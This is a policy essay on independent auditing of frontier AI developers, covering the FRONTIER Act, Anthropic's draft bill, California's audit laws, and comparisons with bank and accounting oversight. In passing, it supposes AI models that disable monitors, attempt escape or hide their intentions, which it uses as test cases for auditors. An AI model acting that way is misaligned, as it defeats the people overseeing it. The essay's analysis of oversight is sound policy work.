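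A similar scheme for AI would need a way to measure auditors' accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A public body could ask a developer to build a test model with a hidden flaw, such as a habit of disabling monitors under unusual conditions, and include it among the models an auditor examines. Auditors that found more planted flaws could receive more assignments and higher fees, whichever company they were auditing. Auditors might become better at finding planted flaws than natural ones, so the planted flaws would need to vary. The developer would also have to keep the secret from its own auditors, so somebody outside the company should choose the flaws.

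## What follows from a bad finding

An auditor with a secure appointment and no stake in the developer may be quicker to report a serious problem, but the developer may still be free to ignore the report. The force of a finding can range from private advice to an order to stop a model.

| Effect of a finding | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The auditor advises the company | Goodfire at OpenAI; the auditors promised under the White House accord |
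| The auditor tells the public | METR at Anthropic; the Illinois audits from 2028, in summary |
| An official receives the finding | Outside tests under the EU code, through the developer's own report; the FRONTIER Act; a bill that Anthropic has drafted |
| The company has a duty to act | The FRONTIER Act, which requires an answer to the auditor but does not clearly require a fix |
| Somebody can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act; a federal judge under Anthropic's draft |

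No auditor in the table can stop a model, and the two American bills are not law.

### Agreements that oblige nobody to act

The voluntary agreements of 2026 stop at the second row. METR could publish a finding that a new Claude model was dangerous, and Anthropic could release the model the next day without breaking the agreement. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators can find risks the developer missed and make sure it knows about them before a release, but they can't veto the release. His remarks appear in a Chinese summary of the CNBC story, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

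The company can also end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that the company could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication. Such a contract would not need a new law. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model until it had answered the auditor's findings in writing, and agree to pay a large sum to a third party if it broke the promise.

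Some evaluators have less power to publish than METR. Reuters saw a contract with terms, already in use at AI companies, that can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the company's consent.

Publication can still put pressure on a company through its customers, investors and legislators. But the Belfer Center found no specific and proportionate public response to 86% of the significant adverse findings it examined, so this pressure is often weak. A written warning may matter more after an accident, when the company would find it hard to claim it had not known about the problem.

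The Illinois audits will have somewhat more force, because an auditor who reports a material deviation from the developer's framework also gives the state evidence of a possible violation.

### A bad report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the most detailed procedure. Suppose it had become law, and that on 1 March 2029 an IVO, the licensed auditor, reported that a very large developer's monitoring missed too many attempts by its models to escape control. The latest dates for each step would be:

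- 1 March: the Commerce Department and the developer receive the report at the same time.
- 15 March: the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
- 22 March: the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- 31 March: the developer sends the department a post-assessment report, with its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

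Suppose that on 10 May the IVO determines that a newer model can defeat the improved monitoring. The IVO has until 17 May to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The developer must send its response and the opinion to the department within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

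The process is faster if the IVO determines on 10 May that the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by 13 May. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or use inside the company. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

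If the Secretary served the order on 14 May, it would expire by 28 June at the latest. The developer would have until 24 May to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so one issued on 25 June would run until 23 September. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

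These orders would also cover modified versions of the model and any new model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Where the procedure could stall

The procedure might take years to begin. A very large developer would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. The bill gives the department 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no date for the first licence. If the department used all 180 days and took another six months to license an IVO, developers would not need one until about two years after the bill became law. The first report could come six months later.

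The department might also lack the staff to do this work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the auditors and review incident reports. The bill creates this post in its list of definitions, which says that the Secretary shall appoint the person. No other section establishes an office, authorises money for it or gives it special powers to hire technical experts. The only fees the bill allows would pay for registering developers. Congress could provide money separately, but until then the most important AI regulator in the United States might be one person with borrowed staff. A developer that disliked a rule might also argue in court that a definition was not enough to create an office with such broad powers.

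The most serious gap in the example appears on 22 March, if the IVO says that the developer's fixes are inadequate. The bill requires the developer to describe its fixes but does not expressly require it to make them. The department could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made them, but the bill does not clearly let it order the developer to make them unless the risk is catastrophic and imminent. The department's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. However, that phrase appears among the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could dispute whether it applies to developers.

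A developer that broke its own framework could face a fine of $1 million a day and a court order to comply, but one that followed a framework the IVO considered inadequate might face neither, as long as it answered the IVO's letters on time. Fathom, which supports the bill, has asked Congress to give the government more tools to close such gaps early.

The public would see little of this dispute. The bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's original report, but not the post-assessment report or the opinion on the fixes. Someone who read the public version on 31 March would learn that the monitoring was weak and might see recommended fixes, but would not learn that the IVO had rejected the developer's plan nine days earlier.

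Even the emergency procedure allows for delay. The 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, so an auditor with a strong suspicion could spend weeks confirming it. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which an official could take to include any serious risk that already exists, or only a disaster expected within days. The narrower reading would exclude many of the dangers that worry AI researchers, such as a model that hides its intentions until it has a better opportunity to act.

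The Secretary could also do nothing. The bill sets no deadline for deciding on a referral and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. Congress would hear of any order within three days, and the public would see final orders, perhaps with redactions. State attorneys general who had signed up for referrals would know about one the Secretary ignored, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

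### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed requiring officials to go through a judge to stop a model. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, as in the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a model only over an imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

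An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Even if the department agreed with the evaluator, it could not halt the model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend the model on its own, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

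Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considers the government's burden "absurdly high". The department would have to show in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to the department's view, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Mowshowitz reproduces this criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, along with a milder one from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock prefers the draft's rules on auditors' access and continuing employment to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thinks the draft's emergency power is significantly weaker.

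Bullock also gives the best reason for the weaker power, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic has cause to worry about this. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and US export controls later forced it to halt access to two of its models. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government therefore already had a way to stop a model, and had used it without any of the procedures in either bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan says that emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would also give companies some protection from halts imposed without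 set procedures.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's statement and answers that workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wants the government to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that even with workplace dangers, the government can get a temporary court order without giving notice, which he regards as effectively stopping first and arguing later.

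The standard of proof probably matters more than the few days it takes to reach a judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 45-day halt costs $50 million a day, or $2.25 billion, and would prevent a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is more than about 1 in 900. A judge who required proof that the catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse to stop a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing it. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion instead, the chance would have to be above 22.5% to justify the halt. A sensible law would therefore require less certainty as the possible loss grew, whether an official or a judge made the decision.

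A law could also combine the two approaches. The Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately, and a judge could review it within a week while the order stayed in force. The FRONTIER Act generally keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, so a company could lose as much as 45 days to an unjustified halt. Early review would leave less room for political abuse without keeping a dangerous model running while the judge decides.

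### Who should have the power to compel

In both bills, private auditors find the facts and public authorities decide whether to stop a model. Some researchers want governments to do more of the testing too. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., AIES 2024) compares nine audit regimes in other industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. The paper cites the scale of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. It recommends leaving governance and security audits, and tests that only query the model, largely to private firms under public oversight.

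A public tester has no client to lose and can hold classified information about weapons. It can also pass a finding to an official with legal powers without going through the developer. But public testers are hard to staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people, and the FRONTIER Act does not authorise a budget for its new office. Governments also find it hard to match what developers pay.

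The main argument for private expertise under public control, which Fathom supports, is that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. This is a good reason to let private specialists design tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide what a company may do, since that also depends on how much risk the public is willing to accept.

A veto over releases would let an auditor already inside the company act within hours, without having to convince a Secretary who might be close to the developer. But a private auditor, such as a nonprofit evaluator, is not accountable to voters. If a Secretary wrongly blocked a valuable medical model or allowed a dangerous one, Congress could demand an explanation and voters could punish the president. A veto would also distort the auditor's judgment, because it might block too much for fear of being blamed for a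 catastrophe, or too little in order to keep its appointment.

Elections are an imperfect answer because a catastrophe could hurt people abroad who cannot vote in American elections, and voters cannot judge a decision they never hear about. These are reasons to require officials to explain their decisions publicly, and even stronger reasons to require it of a private body.

If an IVO rejected a developer's fixes, the best arrangement would probably require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations by a fixed date unless the department excused it. The department would have 30 days to decide and would publish its reasons, with any dangerous details removed. The IVO's finding would then have consequences even if officials did nothing, but they could still overrule an unreasonable IVO. In the earlier example, the developer could not leave its monitoring unrepaired just because the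 danger was not yet imminent.

States may also be able to force a developer to act. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Such suits can be slow, and judges may lack technical help, but the suits do not depend on a federal official being willing to intervene. Calvin says Anthropic's draft appears to remove states' power to stop a model even when it threatens their residents with imminent catastrophe. Cimino has said the company will revise the draft to clarify that states keep an important role in areas such as regulating whether a developer can shut down its models.

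### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has defended its embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking before it hurts the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect.

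The comparison with bank examiners works well as an argument for access. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and a team that stays in the building is more likely to manage that than one that visits for four days. Bank examiners still get more access than METR does. For example, they can read customers' loan files, while METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data.

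The bigger difference between bank supervisors and AI evaluators is what they can do after finding a problem. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank supervision specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in its management. In extreme cases they can close it. Hill said she did not know what the evaluators were for without powers like these. If AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without the government's help.

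METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, which is an advantage over bank examiners in the United States, whose reports on individual banks are generally confidential. But a bank's customers need those reports less, because the examiner's agency can force the bank to act and the government insures most of their deposits. The public has no such protection from a frontier developer and has only what METR publishes, so redactions do more damage in AI than secrecy does in banking.

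Banking also shows that legal powers are not enough if supervisors hesitate to use them. Hill acknowledged that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures and have often been accused of being too close to the banks. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI regulator with the powers in the FRONTIER Act could make the same mistake. Continuous supervision is also expensive, and Hill warned that it can favour large firms, which can afford it more easily than smaller competitors.

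### When an approved model does harm

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, even if its assessment was favourable. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack that injured no one could not sue the IVO. The claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of it, however poor its judgment.

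The practical argument for this immunity is that few small evaluators would accept work that could bankrupt them. Even METR's recent $71 million in commitments would cover only about 7% of a single $1 billion loss. Without immunity, the market might be left to giant consulting firms with more conflicts of interest. But immunity also removes one reason for an auditor to be careful, and it could keep useful evidence secret. A lawsuit can force an auditor to disclose what it saw and why it dismissed a warning. Under the bill, an injured person could not demand such documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

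The government would be difficult to sue as well, because federal law generally protects officials' discretionary decisions, such as a Secretary's refusal to issue an emergency order. That leaves the developer as the party to sue. The bill does not give developers the immunity it gives auditors, and Cimino says that Anthropic's draft also leaves developers' liability intact. The developer should bear the responsibility, since it built the model, earned money from it and decided to release it.

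A favourable audit could still help a developer persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. Congress could limit this by stating that an audit is never a complete defence and that a court must consider what the auditor examined and what the developer knew. A developer that had passed an audit of biological risk could not then use the report to defend itself in a lawsuit brought by the victims of a cyberattack.

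## Who oversees the auditors

If the victims of a catastrophe cannot sue a careless auditor, someone else has to detect the carelessness. Nobody has that job yet for frontier AI. The United States created a body to inspect financial auditors in 2002, after one of the world's largest audit firms approved false accounts and then collapsed.

### Enron and the inspector that followed

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after investors learned that it had hidden much of its debt in partnerships outside its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as a federal inquiry began, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing public companies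 that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had almost ceased to exist.

Andersen had some oversight, because large American audit firms used to review one another's work every three years. It announced a favourable review by Deloitte a month after Enron went bankrupt. Deloitte may well have reviewed Andersen honestly, but firms that took turns reviewing one another had little reason to be harsh.

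For audits of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audit firms must register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards, inspects past audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from these audits. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on money from the firms it inspects.

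The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It picks most audits for their risk, for example because the client is complex or the firm has had trouble in that area before, and some at random. Inspectors then read the auditor's working papers on the hardest parts of the audit and question the people who did it. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct.

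In 2024 the PCAOB found at least one such deficiency in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the figure was 20%, down from 26%. The PCAOB looks for risky audits to review, so these rates do not describe audits in general. Still, they show that experienced auditors with detailed standards, in a field about a century older than frontier AI auditing, often sign opinions they cannot support.

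Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the auditor's country allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

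Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and through them and a contact still working there, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect. Staff used the lists to revise the audit files before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

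The PCAOB's position has weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already supervises it. The provision was removed in the Senate. The PCAOB's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB about 9% smaller than the previous year's. An inspector of AI auditors could be weakened in the same way, especially if it antagonized an industry with allies in government.

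### What the different instruments catch

The PCAOB combines several instruments that lawmakers could also use separately.

| Instrument | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration on a public list | Unregistered operators; auditors that attract complaints | Bad work that nobody complains about |
| Licensing before the auditor may work | Too little expertise; obvious conflicts of interest | A decline in quality after the licence arrives |
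| Professional standards | Skipped steps and undocumented conclusions | Poor judgment within the rules; new risks |
| Inspection of past audits | Conclusions that the auditor's own records do not support | Evidence the auditor never saw |
| Repeat audits by a second team | Problems the first team missed | Blind spots that both teams share |
| Liability | Carelessness that caused provable harm | Bad audits that happened to do no harm |

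The other instruments depend on discipline, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, although discipline itself detects nothing. Repeat audits, one of the changes in the Gujarat pollution experiment, come closest to testing whether the auditor was right, but they are expensive. If a second team rechecks one audit in ten and finds 60% of what the first team missed, it directly catches only 6% of the missed problems. Most of the benefit has to come from auditors working harder because they do not know which audits the second team will recheck.

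### California's two laws

California has chosen to oversee auditors mainly through registration and voluntary designation. AB 1405 and a rewritten SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. An earlier version of SB 813 that would have protected developers from some lawsuits had failed.

SB 813 lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO. The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must write criteria for designation, including expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Those procedures must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity or competence.

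Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance and funding. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so legislators might not learn from these reports whether it has ever found a problem.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would probably fall outside that definition. California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits as of July, according to the Assembly Committee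 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and neither new law adds one. The registry may therefore cover little of the auditing done at frontier developers until another law requires audits there.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a list of the laws it audits against, and a description of its procedures and why it considers them reliable. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires no exam or minimum level of skill to register, though registered auditors must assign competent people to each audit.

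Registered auditors take on more demanding duties once they start work:

- They may not audit systems they helped to build, or companies in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
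- The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access.
- The auditor must keep the report and the documents behind it for ten years.

The rule on job talks would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the law had been in force and had covered that assessment. Legislators weakened the rule before enacting it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version lets them start negotiating as soon as they finish.

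The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, but they will rarely see the auditor's work. Complaints will most likely come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report violations.

The agency may investigate a complaint, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fine. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that expressly banned knowing misrepresentation in audit reports. AB 1405 no longer contains that clause, but a dishonest report would still breach the duty to exercise impartial judgment.

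AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and report contents, which avoids duplicate rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. But the large accounting firms were the ones that declined to give assurance on platforms' algorithms in Europe, and their professional standards did not prevent them from declining.

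California does not plan to inspect or repeat past audits. The requirement to keep records for ten years would at least make inspection possible if the legislature later wanted it.

The duties begin at different times, partly because Governor Gavin Newsom tried to bring them forward later in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) gives the new dates.

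| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes its requirements and criteria for IVOs (the statute allowed until 1 January 2028) |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency completes key work on the registry |
| 1 January 2029 | The statutory ban on unregistered auditors begins |

Funding problems could delay the registry. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. Fees could be lower, since many more auditors may register under a law that covers audits of all kinds of AI, and the legislature could pay part of the cost.

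### The November recommendations

The order also asked a group of experts whether California should go further. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and license IVOs. The IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

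The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors rarely say this about their own position in public, and a licence alone would not remove the pressure.

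Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. A surcharge makes thorough audits more expensive, so if the state adopts one, it would do better to spend the money on inspecting the audits.

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts, co-wrote the main academic case for competing private regulators. The recommendations would give the state a larger role than California's current laws do, but they have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

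### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Department more control over IVOs. Besides getting its plan of methods approved, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The department could take advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks.

Its rules would require it to revoke a licence if it found any of the following:

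- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified do not have, or did not have, adequate safeguards;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to comply with its duties under the Act's section on verification.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. A developer that did the same in its own post-assessment report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for the IVO. The IVO could lose its licence, and a deliberate lie to the department might also be a crime under the general federal law on false statements. The bill gives the department few options for dealing with a merely careless auditor short of ending its business.

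That could make the department reluctant to act. When Andersen collapsed, the five largest audit firms became four, and prosecutors have since been wary of destroying another. In 2005 KPMG admitted to fraud in selling tax shelters, and the Justice Department settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. If only three IVOs could assess a frontier model, revoking one licence might leave a developer with no available auditor. Fines and temporary limits on taking new clients would be easier to use.

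The auditors who check compliance for "large" developers would avoid most of this oversight because they would not need a licence. The bill requires them to be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but its ban on misrepresentation applies only to IVOs. However, these auditors would not get the IVOs' immunity from lawsuits.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on the IVO market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and independence, and recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after enactment, perhaps before any IVO had finished an assessment. The bill does not require the GAO to check the quality of individual assessments.

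### Judging an auditor by what happens later

The fourth ground for revocation is the most ambitious, because it makes an auditor's licence depend on the safety of the models it approved. An IVO could keep its licence if it had already reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and the failure came from the developer not making them. A warning in a supplemental report also counts, so an IVO that discovered its own mistake would have a good reason to report it quickly.

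An IVO could get the same protection with less effort by warning about everything. It could list 200 weaknesses and recommend a fix for each, knowing that no developer would make them all. If something went wrong, the relevant warning would probably be on the list. But the developer and the department would have trouble telling which few items mattered. The department could discourage this by making IVOs rank their recommendations and by giving less credit for warnings near the bottom.

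The rule works badly if the department waits for disasters. In the earlier example, two auditors each approve four models a year, and each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the lenient auditor and a 0.1% chance with the strict one. If the department initially thinks an auditor is equally likely to be lenient or strict, five years without a catastrophe should lower its estimate that the auditor is lenient only from 50% to about 45%. Even after about 17 years, the lenient auditor would have only a 50% chance of a catastrophe on its record.

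The bill requires only a finding that the safeguards were inadequate, not a catastrophe. The department would learn much more by using its power to order a second assessment. Suppose a lenient auditor misses a serious problem in 30% of its assessments and a strict one in 10%. If a second team able to catch every missed problem repeated ten assessments and found none, the chance that the auditor was lenient would fall from 50% to about 7%. If the team could catch only half of the missed problems, the same result would lower the chance to about 25%.

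These numbers are invented, but they also illustrate a flaw in the rule. The strict auditor has a 65% chance of having missed at least one serious problem in ten assessments. If one such miss were enough to show that a model's safeguards were inadequate, the department would eventually have to revoke most good auditors' licences. By the same standard, none of the four largest accounting firms would still be in business. Under a better rule, the department would consider how often an auditor misses problems, and revoke a licence immediately only for dishonesty or gross carelessness.

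A second assessment is also a judgment about benefits and risks, which two competent auditors might make differently. A department that disliked an IVO's conclusions could choose an assessor likely to disagree with them. Repeat assessments would be fairer evidence if they tested specific findings, such as how many attempts at misuse a monitor caught, and if the department in most cases chose at random which assessments to repeat.

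### Who writes the standards

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with a defined set of expectations, and called the California laws a small step in that direction.

In July, California legislators were considering a version of SB 813 under which a seven-member commission would have written two standards for AI auditing, one for minimum compliance with state law and the other for systems that went well beyond it. The commission would have included two members from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the attorney general and the president of the Board of Accountancy. Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal but still thought it was premature for the state to have its own framework for IVOs.

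The commission would have resembled the board that David Manheim and colleagues propose in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argue that publishing a fixed set of standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and several bodies may issue inconsistent standards that nobody follows. They want a permanent board to keep revising the methods, as comparable bodies do in aviation and accounting. They also want audits to cover both how a company develops a model and the finished product.

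Letting companies write their own benchmarks greatly weakened the European platform audits. A board would help with this problem and give an inspector grounds to call an audit deficient. But whoever controls the board would decide what counts as a good audit. American accountants wrote the auditing standards for public companies through their professional association until Congress ended that arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In frontier AI, nearly everyone with enough expertise to write a standard works for a developer, an evaluator or a government. The two industry seats in California's proposal seem a reasonable way to get that expertise without giving industry control.

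Standards boards deal mainly with hired auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues, examines auditors with no contract, such as academics, journalists and campaigners. They found many of the best-known failures of algorithms, but companies can refuse them access or threaten to sue. The paper proposes a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide what to examine, and an oversight board to accredit outside auditors and arrange their access.

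For frontier AI, such a board could let a few accredited researchers examine a model that an official auditor had already approved. These researchers would have no client to please and could build a reputation by finding what the auditor missed. Giving them full access would be unsafe, but just letting them run their own tests on an unreleased model would be a useful check.

### How much an auditor should have to pay

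Lawmakers could keep a lawsuit from bankrupting a small auditor by capping damages, instead of giving IVOs near-total immunity as the FRONTIER Act does. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company owes at most €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence, but there is no cap for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. Germany raised the cap in 2021, after Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts EY had approved for years, turned out to be missing €1.9 billion.

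A similar rule for AI might cap an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at ten times the audit fee. For a $1 million audit, the auditor would risk $10 million, an amount it could probably insure. This would restore some of the incentive to be careful that full immunity removes. It would cover only a small fraction of the losses from a billion-dollar cyberattack, so the victims would still have to sue the developer.

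Courts would still review only the audits that came before a disaster. They are also prone to hindsight bias, since a warning sign that looked trivial during the audit can seem obvious once people have died. Published standards would protect a careful auditor, who could show what a competent auditor was expected to do at the time.

### The auditor as a security risk

An auditor of frontier AI may hold unreleased test results, descriptions of weak safeguards and details of how to misuse a model. These might be easier to steal from a nonprofit with 50 staff than from the developer. An auditor that works for several developers is an even more attractive target.

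Under California's SB 813, an IVO could lose its designation for lapses in cybersecurity, but AB 1405 sets no specific security duties for registered auditors. Legislators also dropped that bill's earlier limits on what auditors could disclose about a client. Developers will presumably write confidentiality terms into their contracts with auditors, and those terms can be much broader than the public interest requires. A law that defined what an auditor must keep secret, and what it may always report, would be harder for developers to abuse than contract terms.

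The rules should also leave auditors willing to admit mistakes. METR has disclosed its own security incidents, and regulators should want such disclosures. If auditors could lose their licences over any lapse, they would be tempted to hide lapses, and a developer might not learn in time that somebody had seen its secrets. The rules should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported error.

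Security restrictions can also hinder oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could stop a compliance auditor from taking notes or from copying and keeping documents. The published conclusion might then be the only record of the audit outside the developer's premises, and an inspector could not check whether the evidence supported it. To allow that check, the auditor's working papers could stay on the developer's premises, where an inspector could read them, in sealed storage that neither the developer nor the auditor could alter alone.

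Inspectors of AI audits would also need access to the model. A financial inspector can reread an old ledger, but a developer may have changed or retired a model within months of its audit. The FRONTIER Act requires supporting materials to be kept for five years but does not specify whether they include a copy of the model. Unless somebody keeps the exact version the auditor tested, with its tools and safeguards, nobody can properly repeat the test.

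### Who checks the checker

Anyone who inspects the auditors could also be careless or biased, and so could whoever inspects the inspector. Adding more layers of review does not solve this if they all have the same incentives. Deloitte's review of Andersen, for example, gave investors no useful warning.

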